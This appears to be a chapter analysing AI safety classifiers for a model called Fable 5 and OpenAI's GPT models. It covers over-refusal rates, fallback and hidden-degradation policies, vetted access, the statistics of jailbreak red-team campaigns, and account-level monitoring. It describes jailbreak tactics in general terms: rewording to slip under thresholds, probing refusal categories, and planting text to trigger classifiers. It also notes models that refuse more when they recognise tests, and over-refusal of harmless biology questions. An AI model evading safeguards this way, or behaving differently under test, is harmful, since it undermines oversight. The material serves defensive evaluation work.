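Anthropic had two main reasons for using a broad classifier. First, Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted partners because it finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Second, a broad classifier is quicker to build than a precise one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a more refined biology classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

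The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. If the threshold were at the edge of the harmful requests, a change of wording that slightly lowered every request's score would let some of them through. With a wide margin, the requests that get through are mostly ones that the operator blocked only as a precaution. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic judged that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then was of this kind. A margin gives much less protection against a good disguise, which can turn a very high score into a very low one.

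Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with a refusal rate of 0.05% of exchanges, because a session contains many exchanges. If a typical session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, flags in 5% of sessions would mean flags in about 0.26% of exchanges. The 5% also includes correct flags, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

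Users soon found flags that were hard to defend. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer within days. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher at the Gates Foundation, reported being switched on the first message of almost every session, including one where he typed only "hello!"

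One possible cause is text that the user never typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Famulare said that no project files or tool calls were involved, so his case remains unexplained. But because the classifiers check everything, outsiders could presumably plant alarming text on a web page to stop assistants from working with it, which would be an indirect prompt injection aimed at the classifier.

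In August, Anthropic changed its biology classifier to flag fewer harmless requests. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, got experts' comments on the changes, and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, biology requests triggered about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork should now usually get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't give its recall, so it is unclear whether it misses more harmful requests than the old one. The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added in June, by contrast, flags more routine coding and debugging.

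### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test that has not been peer-reviewed, measured it from outside Anthropic in June 2026. The first 15 questions in each of eight MMLU subjects were sent separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with instructions to give only the letter of the answer. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, received the same questions as a control.

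| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes, while Opus 4.8, the control, answered them all. It is fairly clear that Fable 5's extra safeguards were responsible, because the questions and the software were the same.

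The 36% depends on the choice of subjects, however, and is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would be blocked. All the blocks were in four subjects, where the rate was 72%. The samples are also so small that a true rate of 80% could produce 15 blocks out of 15, and a true rate of 20% could produce none. The result for biology probably reflects a policy rather than a malfunction, since Anthropic has said it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It also predates the August update, which was meant to fix this kind of mistake.

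Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports very low over-refusal rates. This doesn't contradict the outside test, because those rates cover prompts about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity, but not biology. An operator that publishes a single over-refusal rate should say which subjects it covers and whether the classifiers were running.

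The outside test used only textbook questions on computer security, which Anthropic's rules allow. Security professionals ask for more than that, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have faced high refusal rates on several companies' leading models.

### Refusing or cutting off the response

The simplest response to a flag is a refusal, but an attacker who sees one knows that the service caught the attempt, so he can change something and try again. A fuller explanation helps him more. When Anthropic's API blocks a request to Fable 5, it returns a category for the refusal. Honest developers need the category to decide what their software should do next, but an attacker learns from it which classifier he has to beat. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a sample refusal that suggests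 rephrasing the request if the user thinks the flag is a mistake, which helps attackers as well as honest users.

An operator can make this probing more expensive by charging for blocked requests. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to biology, AI development and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic says these categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but a user blocked by mistake in one of them still pays.

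A refusal usually leaves an honest user without an answer and somewhat irritated, but it can do more damage in automated work. In the outside test of Fable 5, the software received a block as an error, and the author warned that one such error could halt a much larger job. A partial refusal may do less harm. In an example from OpenAI, the default version of GPT-5.5 won't write code to exploit a published flaw but offers to help identify which systems have it.

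When the service cuts off a response midway, an attacker keeps the text already on the screen and learns roughly which passage triggered the flag. An honest user loses a half-finished piece of work and, on Fable 5, pays for the part the model wrote.

This matters more when a model works through a long task by itself. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A legitimate tester would have lost all that work. An attacker might have been able to keep the early steps and continue with another model, so the count of flagged attempts somewhat overstates the protection.

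### Handing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic usually sends flagged Fable 5 requests to a fallback model instead of refusing them. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the service reruns it on a model from the less capable Opus line. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the response with the name of the model that wrote it. The fallback at launch was Opus 4.8, which still receives flagged cybersecurity requests, but flagged biology and chemistry requests now go to Opus 5. On the API, developers have to turn the fallback on themselves.

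Anthropic calls automatically switching to a weaker model a far better experience than a refusal, and for most false flags that is surely right. Opus 4.8 answered every question that Fable 5 blocked in the outside test. But the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and switching back may trigger the classifier again because the flagged message is still there. Users who would rather edit the message can turn off the automatic switch so that a flag pauses the conversation instead.

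An attacker learns as much from the notice as from a refusal, and also gets a second model to try. Handing over a flagged request is therefore only as safe as the fallback model. In one of Anthropic's tests, which ran the models without safeguards, Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 88.4% of attempts, while the fallback, Opus 4.8, did so in 8.8%. A hand-over removes most of the extra danger if the classifier flags the request. Opus also has its own safeguards, which may block the request. The operator has to repeat this comparison whenever it upgrades the fallback.

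The notice can also fail to reach the user. Famulare described his switches in Claude Code as silent, although Anthropic had promised to tell users about every switch. According to the system card, some interfaces record each switch as an event in the session. A user who doesn't look at those events could easily mistake the weaker model's work for Fable 5's.

### Weakening the answer in secret

Anthropic at first handled requests about developing frontier language models differently. Fable 5 would answer them less effectively rather than hand them to another model, and the safeguards would not be visible to the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes. According to the passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could alter the prompt, add numbers to the model's activations to steer its behaviour (steering vectors), or use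 a small set of additional trained weights. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The case for secrecy was stronger than the reaction to it might suggest. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard until they find its limits, so the operator needs a robust classifier and a wide margin. If the safeguard is invisible, an attacker who doesn't know he has been caught has no reason to change his approach. Anthropic said in a statement, which Willison reproduces, that invisible safeguards could be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

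Weakening a flagged user's answers works only while the user doesn't notice. A company that trains its own models is unusually well equipped to compare Fable 5's answers with those of another model, and Anthropic had described the method in a public document. An honest researcher who received a weakened answer might have blamed his own idea or published a misleading test of the model. He also couldn't have reported a mistake he didn't know about, so the operator would have lost one of its main ways of finding false positives. That makes the claim of very few false positives hard to check.

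Researchers objected within a day. Nathan Lambert, one of the best known, called the policy "appalling", and critics warned that it would interfere with academic work. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept the restriction, citing its terms of service and national security.

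Secretly weakening answers after a flag seems a poor choice for most public chatbots. In the illustrative example above, 98% of flags were wrong, so nearly everyone who received a weakened answer would be an honest user with no reason to doubt it. In medicine or engineering, acting on such an answer could cause the kind of harm the safeguard was meant to prevent.

### Giving vetted users fuller access

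None of these responses helps the honest penetration tester, whose requests look just like an attacker's. An operator can instead check who the user is and relax the safeguards for people it trusts. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through its Daybreak programme. The versions in use in 2026 grew out of an earlier arrangement for GPT-5.5, in which the model refused by default to write exploit code for a published flaw but wrote it for verified defenders. To get help using that code against a live system, those defenders needed GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less rather than to be more capable.

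In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two levels of approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Daybreak Blue as meant for defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red as also covering offensive tasks. OpenAI has since extended the scheme to newer models:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
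|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
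| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A user with Blue approval therefore gets more help from some older models than an unapproved user does, but usually no more from the newest ones. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables it, and even Red approval leaves some safeguards in place. Anthropic has similar schemes, including a Cyber Verification Program for its Opus models and a Life Sciences Verification Program.

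Vetting takes honest users' time and intrudes on their privacy, because they may have to prove their identity and describe their work. It also favours established organisations. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, so an independent researcher may have to do without tools that a large company's security team can use. Approved organisations can't pass the access on to their customers, which rules out many products.

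A rejected attacker learns little from the scheme about how to word a request, but he learns that an approved account is worth stealing. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required phishing-resistant logins for its more permissive models. These logins don't stop a dishonest employee, or a tester who exceeds what a client has authorised. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks GPT-5.5-Cyber to try an exploit on a live target. The model builds a tool to do this and tests it on a vulnerable local server, though nothing in the prompt proves that the user has permission to attack the target. OpenAI has to rely on vetting users and monitoring what they do once approved.

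## Red teaming the service and reading the results

Operators can use test sets and thresholds to see how their classifiers handle existing conversations, but attackers write new ones and adapt them to whatever the service blocks. Red teaming is the closest an operator can get to seeing such attacks before real attackers try them. The results are easy to misread because serious jailbreaks are so rare that a large campaign may find only one or two.

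### How a campaign works

Anthropic's red-teaming campaigns are the best documented. Cunningham and colleagues ran one against each of their four classifier systems, largely following the protocol Sharma and colleagues had used.

The operator first chooses target questions, which are forbidden requests that testers must get the service to answer. Anthropic used eight, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and asked for one technique that would get detailed answers to all of them. A single question wouldn't be enough, because a jailbreak that works on few other requests might still get it answered. Questions also become less useful once testers have worked on them for months and developers have trained against the resulting attacks. For its last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight. It gave testers the old questions and their marking schemes to practise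 on, and found that sample questions improved the submissions.

The operator then has to recruit testers and decide what to pay for. Anthropic ran its programme with help from HackerOne, which organises bounties for security flaws. Anthropic paid testers according to how many questions a technique got the chatbot to answer, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. It later raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, cut them for techniques that worked on fewer questions, and added a 5% bonus for each additional answer at least three-quarters as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers look for what earns money, so a scheme like this will find fewer narrow jailbreaks even if many exist.

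These sums are modest for the work involved. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the fourth system and found one high-risk vulnerability. A full $35,000 payment for it would have come to about $20 per hour of testing. People with the rarest skills may have better offers, and a hostile government might value a working jailbreak at much more.

Operators also have to decide how much access to give testers. Participants in Anthropic's bounty attacked the defended model through an API. Some may have joined for the free access, so Anthropic counted queries only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Other testers have received much more access, including classifier scores and models with no safeguards, so their results are hard to compare with those of a bounty.

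To grade an answer, Anthropic first asks an unprotected model the same question. A language model turns that model's answer into a rubric of the key information a good answer should contain, and further calls to a language model check the tester's answer against the rubric. The tester's answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as the unprotected model's answer.

Scoring answers against a list of criteria is much better than checking whether the model refused, but the score only counts how many criteria an answer meets, and some steps in making a weapon are harder than others. An answer that meets 40% of the criteria passes as harmless even if it contains the one step an amateur couldn't have worked out. The standard also shifts with the model, and half the detail of a strong model's answer may be more dangerous than a weaker model's full answer.

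Cybersecurity is easier to grade because a program can check whether an exploit works. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company first asks whether a jailbreak unlocks anything its policies forbid. If so, it measures how much ability the model loses under the jailbreak, using the same ExploitBench test of browser flaws that Anthropic ran on Fable 5.

The operator also has to record how much effort testers spend, because a count of jailbreaks means little without it. Anthropic asked testers how long each jailbreak had taken, and estimated the total hours on the fourth system from API logs divided into five-minute blocks. Testers can misremember their hours, and the logs don't include time spent thinking away from the keyboard. Counting queries is more objective, but 198,000 queries in 1,736 hours average one every 32 seconds, so many must have come from scripts or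 been small variations on one idea.

Finally, the operator fixes what the testers found and tests again. The retest should include variations on the wording the testers submitted, because otherwise a fix that blocks only that wording would pass. It should also cover the whole service, including the software around the classifier.

### What counts as a serious finding

Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the unprotected model's rubric score. Their main claim about the fourth system is that no attack got answers at that level to all eight, which is a stricter standard for an attack to meet.

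The one high-risk vulnerability that testers found in the fourth system must therefore have worked on six or seven of the eight questions. That makes it a universal jailbreak by the definition of Cunningham and colleagues, which requires success on a majority of the target questions. The paper usually specifies "all eight" when it reports that testers found no universal jailbreak. Shortening this to "no universal jailbreak" makes the system sound stronger than the test showed.

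An attack can fail the stricter standard and still be very useful. Suppose a technique works on 70% of the forbidden questions in a domain, and the eight target questions are a random sample of them. The chance that it answers all eight is

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%, while the chance that it answers six or more is about 55%. Someone with that technique could get most of a long project done. An operator should publish both counts, along with the number of attacks that answered only one or two questions.

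### Whether the later systems are better

The later systems all had lower rates of high-risk vulnerabilities than the older pair of classifiers. The table also assumes that each system was as weak as the older pair, and gives the number of findings to expect in that case and the chance that testers would find as few as they did.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Expected at the older rate | Chance of so few if nothing had improved |
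|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | | |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 4.2 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 10.6 | 0.11 |
| Probe-based system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.7 | 0.15 |

The calculation for the exchange classifier starts with the 15 vulnerabilities found in it and the older pair together. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If the two systems were equally weak and every query had the same independent chance of success, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier. The probability that it would get two or fewer of the 15 is

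Σ C(15, *k*) · 0.245ᵏ · 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25, summed over *k* = 0, 1 and 2

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 15. So even if the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair, one campaign in four would make it look at least this good. The drop from 13 vulnerabilities to 1 sounds decisive, but the fourth system received less than a third as many queries, and about one campaign in seven would produce a result like that by chance.

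Combining the three later systems gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the chance of so few at the older rate is about 0.045. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's newer designs are better as a group, but little evidence about which is best. The probe-based system's lead over the cascade is based on very few findings.

Even these probabilities make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the queries were not independent. A tester who discovers a weakness may send hundreds of queries that exploit it and submit several related attacks. If three of the older system's 13 vulnerabilities came from one idea, for example, it had only 11 separate findings. More data from the same few testers wouldn't remove the problem. The operator would need to group related attacks and analyse the results by tester.

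The campaigns also had different rules. More than three-quarters of the queries to the later systems came from the two campaigns with new questions and rewards. Practice material probably made testers more effective, which would make the later systems look worse than they are. Paying less for techniques that answered fewer questions may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that answered six or seven, which would make those systems look better. Nobody knows which effect was larger. The systems also protected different models.

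The time it takes to find an attack is limited evidence of how well a defense works. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours. The increase is encouraging, but the 100-hour figure is one person's estimate of his own time.

Cunningham and colleagues also note that the fourth system had the longest minimum discovery time, 30 hours. That comparison favours systems with few findings, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery even if both systems are equally hard to break.

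An operator could make such comparisons more reliable by testing the old and new systems at the same time, assigning testers to them at random, and giving both groups the same questions and payments. This costs more, because some testers spend their time attacking a system the operator is about to replace, but it would still cost less than switching to a new design because of a difference that could be due to chance.

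### When testers find nothing

Operators often report that a campaign found no universal jailbreak. The rule of three is a quick way to work out how much that means. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

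Testers made 198,000 queries to the fourth system and found no attack that answered all eight questions. The true rate of such attacks could still be as high as 3 in 198,000, or one in 66,000. The older pair of classifiers had four in 695,000 queries, or about one in 174,000, so the result doesn't rule out that the new system is worse on this measure. Even at the older rate, testers would expect only about one such attack in 198,000 queries, and the chance of finding none would be about one in three.

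The same rule works for hours. If testers have no success in 1,736 hours, the true rate could still be about one success every 580 hours, and ten people working full time would work that many hours in about a week and a half. A determined group could match even a few thousand hours of testing.

More queries lower the upper limit, and an operator would need about 520,000 without a success to bring it below the older pair's observed rate. The two-stage cascade exceeded that number, with 569,000 queries and no attack that got answers to all eight questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

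The arithmetic was correct, but the rule of three only estimates how often attempts like those in the test would succeed, not attempts by people with better methods. A system that withstands half a million mediocre queries may be very hard for most users to break and still fail against one skilled team. An operator worried about such a team has to hire testers of similar ability.

### What different testers find

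A bounty attracts many people with different backgrounds, who try things the operator's staff wouldn't have thought of. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that public programmes produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge.

Anthropic's February 2025 public challenge, now mainly of historical interest, shows why an operator should repeat a bounty when the product changes. Testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of private testing on an overcautious early prototype. The company then put a more practical version online for about a week and invited the public to get past it on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

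Subject-matter experts may know little about jailbreaking, but they can recognise a dangerous answer that a classifier or a language-model grader would miss. In 2025, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. Sixteen of their submissions exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat, and engineers could fix the faults before launch.

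Automated testing is best for work that people find tedious. After every change to the service, a program can replay all the known jailbreaks and thousands of variations. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra and found no material regressions on old attacks. None of the systematic variations produced a working exploit on ExploitBench.

OpenAI also ran programs that searched for new techniques, and these found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company says it put mitigations in place and is still testing them. One measured part of this automated work used the equivalent of running a single Nvidia A100 processor for about 200,000 hours (23 years), not counting the models that wrote the attacks. Most operators couldn't afford that, but they could replay a library of old jailbreaks cheaply.

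Red teams still need people as well as automated attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people beat every defence tested. A search program optimises whatever its designers score, so it may miss a fault in the login system or a harmful answer that its grader rates as harmless. The strongest teams have a person find an approach that partly works, then use a program to refine it.

### Government testers

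The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has probably tested more companies' safeguards than any other outside body. In December 2025 it reported that the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours across successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart.

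This is better evidence of progress than most company figures, because the institute doesn't sell the models and its testers presumably get better with practice. However, the increase applies only to some kinds of request, and Davies's figures from the same institute showed that others can get much less protection. AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Several hours of expert work is still less than a working day, though it is a big improvement on a few minutes.

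AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, have tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before and after release. Anthropic gave the testers prototypes, models with and without safeguards, design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. They could first develop an attack against an unprotected model, then adapt it to each layer of defence. The teams were in touch daily at critical stages.

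The testers found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses individually, but it restructured the defence in response to one, because a patch would have stopped that attack and left the underlying weakness. The testers also built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one. Small findings therefore matter to operators, because an attack that gets answers to two questions may be developed into one that gets answers to all eight.

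In May 2025, OpenAI began similar work with AISI on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings, with OpenAI strengthening the safeguards after each round and AISI attacking them again. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to train the classifiers further. Several described ways harmful material could enter or leave the service without passing through moderation, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

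By the end of testing, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many moderation flags. An ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing one. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, which let them find more faults in less time, so their results overstate what an outsider could have done through the public service.

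CAISI's work with OpenAI in July 2025 mostly concerned attacks on users rather than jailbreaking by them. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent and combined them with a hijacking attack that could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The failure was serious, but it is little evidence of how well the service resists jailbreaking. Before relying on a government test, an operator should check whether it covered hijacking or jailbreaking.

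Access differs so much between campaigns that their results are hard to rank:

| Testers | Extra access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty participants, on Anthropic's probe-based system | Sample questions and rubrics | One high-risk vulnerability |
| AISI and CAISI, on Anthropic's classifiers | Prototypes, unprotected models, design documents and classifier scores | Several universal jailbreaks |
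| AISI, on OpenAI's biology safeguards | Prototypes, unprotected models, the monitor's written reasoning and no account bans | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |
| Four private organisations, on GPT-6 Astra | Feedback on which stage blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| OpenAI's automated search, on GPT-6 Astra | The model's written reasoning and internal safeguard rules | Further jailbreaks |

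Failure by testers with a great deal of access is stronger evidence that the defenses work than failure by members of the public. If the testers succeed, the operator still has to judge whether an attacker could do the same without the scores and documents the testers had. Even if that seems doubtful, the operator shouldn't be very reassured, because attackers have more time than testers and can share what they learn.

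### Tests of OpenAI's newest models

OpenAI tested several models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, without the classifiers and other safeguards around them, and recorded how often they refused to give unsafe help. GPT-6 Astra showed a striking improvement.

| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% |
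| Severe violence | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Most of the difference may be real, but the comparison was unfair to the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had attacking models write the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly, while Astra faced attacks that nobody had adapted to it. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected the low scores. It took half the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used to train Astra. That guards against Astra having learned one attacker's habits, but it doesn't make the prompts any fairer to Sol. A fairer test would have the same attackers start afresh on each model with the same budget.

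OpenAI did something closer to this in a second test, where attackers could read the model's replies and adjust over several turns. The model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. This is the right way to think about persistent users. If a model refused 91.5% of attacks and each attempt were independent, the chance of refusing ten in a row would be

0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

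so more than half of such attackers would succeed within ten tries. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers would stop some of them. Astra did better than earlier models in this test too, which is more convincing than the fixed set because the attackers could respond to its defences.

The private testers' failure to break Astra also depends on what OpenAI counted as a jailbreak. An attack had to unlock forbidden behaviour while preserving enough of the model's ability to do the task. That is a sensible definition of a serious jailbreak, but Astra may still have given forbidden answers that didn't meet it.

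A separate test shows that some unwanted answers need no jailbreak. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its protections on, using biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with Sol's 99%. Some of the 17% that Astra did not refuse may reflect disagreement about what the rules should forbid, and SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that non-refusals vary in risk.

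OpenAI says that intensive automated red teaming for GPT-5.6 found universal jailbreaks and that the company improved the system's coverage of them. It hasn't given a rate comparable to Anthropic's, so it is difficult to tell how much harder the system became to break.

AISI has tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with their safeguards turned off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that both Astra models took over the network's research domain in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. These results measure what the models can do for someone who has already got past the safeguards, not how hard it is to get past them. They still affect how an operator should read a vulnerability rate, because one universal jailbreak in 200,000 queries is a bigger problem on a model that can break into a hardened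 network than on one that can't.

Newer models don't always resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI reported regressions in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and responded by adjusting what the models refuse, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An operator therefore can't apply an older model's red-team results to a newer one, even if it keeps the same classifiers.

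The same passage reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model refuses more often when it recognises a test, red teaming will make it look safer than it is. Nobody has shown that this happened in the jailbreak tests. Operators can reduce the risk by making test conversations resemble ordinary traffic, which is easier for a single question than for a long series of attacks.

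### Fable 5 before and after launch

In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It released the model on 9 June 2026, and as of 30 June it knew of no universal jailbreak. But by 12 June the US government had a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for.

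Anthropic classed this as a minor jailbreak because it unlocked only routine defensive work that the safety margin was meant to block. By that classification, the two results don't conflict. A campaign that looks for one technique to make the chatbot answer most of a set of seriously harmful questions may miss a technique that unlocks a single borderline task, and a bounty that pays mainly for universal jailbreaks gives testers little reason to report one. The operator can run a separate campaign for narrow jailbreaks, with smaller payments and many more questions, but will probably find more than it can fix.

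After launch, a service also has far more users than any red team has members. Suppose it handles 10 million exchanges a day and one in a thousand is a jailbreak attempt. Users would then make 10,000 attempts a day, and in under three weeks they would exceed the 198,000 queries made in Anthropic's last campaign. Most attempts would be cruder than a paid tester's, but they would cover subjects and languages that no list of eight questions includes.

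CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them in response to the report. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Their judgment is some evidence of the safeguards' strength because CAISI is a government body with experience of breaking such systems, but it would be more useful if we knew how many hours they spent, what access they had, which questions they used, and how many they got answered.

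## Logging conversations and finding patterns across them

A red team tests a public chatbot for weeks or months, but users keep trying to jailbreak it for as long as it runs. An operator that stores their conversations can search them for attacks that its classifiers missed or only partly recognised. But the stored text also includes medical questions, legal drafts and company source code, and customers disagree with operators about how long to keep it and who may read it.

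### What a log adds to a classifier

Logs show what a user asked last week or from another account, information that an exchange classifier lacks when it scores a conversation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. One variation may look like a clumsy question, but hundreds from one account are unlikely to be innocent.

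The operator can also identify a harmful project whose parts look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who asked Claude for supplier lists, requests for quotes and tender documents. Each request seemed mundane, but briefings he wrote for his director described the work as a way around European trade controls.

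Logs also help operators link accounts. Freelancers in Russia who were writing software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary work. A classifier would have flagged nothing in those eight, but banning only the ninth would have left the group with eight working accounts. Finally, logs give operators real attacks to use as training examples.

In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute had beaten leading companies' classifiers but set off many flags in the process. They recommended monitoring batches of requests as well as single interactions.

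### Counting flags by account

Although most flags on single exchanges are wrong, several flags on one account are much stronger evidence. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and an innocent user has 200 exchanges in a month. If the flags are independent, the chance of three or more is approximately

*P* = 1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2)

where λ is the expected number of flags. For this user, λ is 200 × 0.0005 = 0.1, and the chance is about one in 6,500. An attacker whose exchanges trigger the classifier 5% of the time can expect ten flags in 200 exchanges, and he reaches three in 99.7% of cases.

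With a million such users and 100 such attackers, the classifier would produce about 100,000 false flags and 1,000 correct ones, so only about 1% of flags would be correct. About 150 innocent users and nearly all the attackers would reach three flags. If reviewers looked only at those accounts, about 40% of the accounts they checked would belong to attackers.

Counting flags works even though this classifier misses 95% of what the attacker sends, but it is slow. The attacker gets his third flag after 60 exchanges on average, and may have what he wanted by then.

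The calculation fails for people whose ordinary work keeps triggering the classifier. If a biology teacher asks about bacteria every day, the classifier might flag 2% of her exchanges.

| Account | Flag rate | Expected flags in 200 exchanges | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 0.05% | 0.1 | 1 in 6,500 |
| Biology teacher | 2% | 4 | 76% |
| Attacker with one account | 5% | 10 | 99.7% |

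If the million users included 1,000 such teachers, about 760 would reach three flags. They would outnumber the attackers and all the other innocent users combined, and the share of correct referrals would fall from 40% to about 10%. Raising the limit to five flags wouldn't help much, because a teacher's count grows almost as reliably as an attacker's. The operator needs to consider what the flagged exchanges have in common. A teacher's probably cover the topics on her syllabus, while an attacker is more likely to reword one forbidden request repeatedly.

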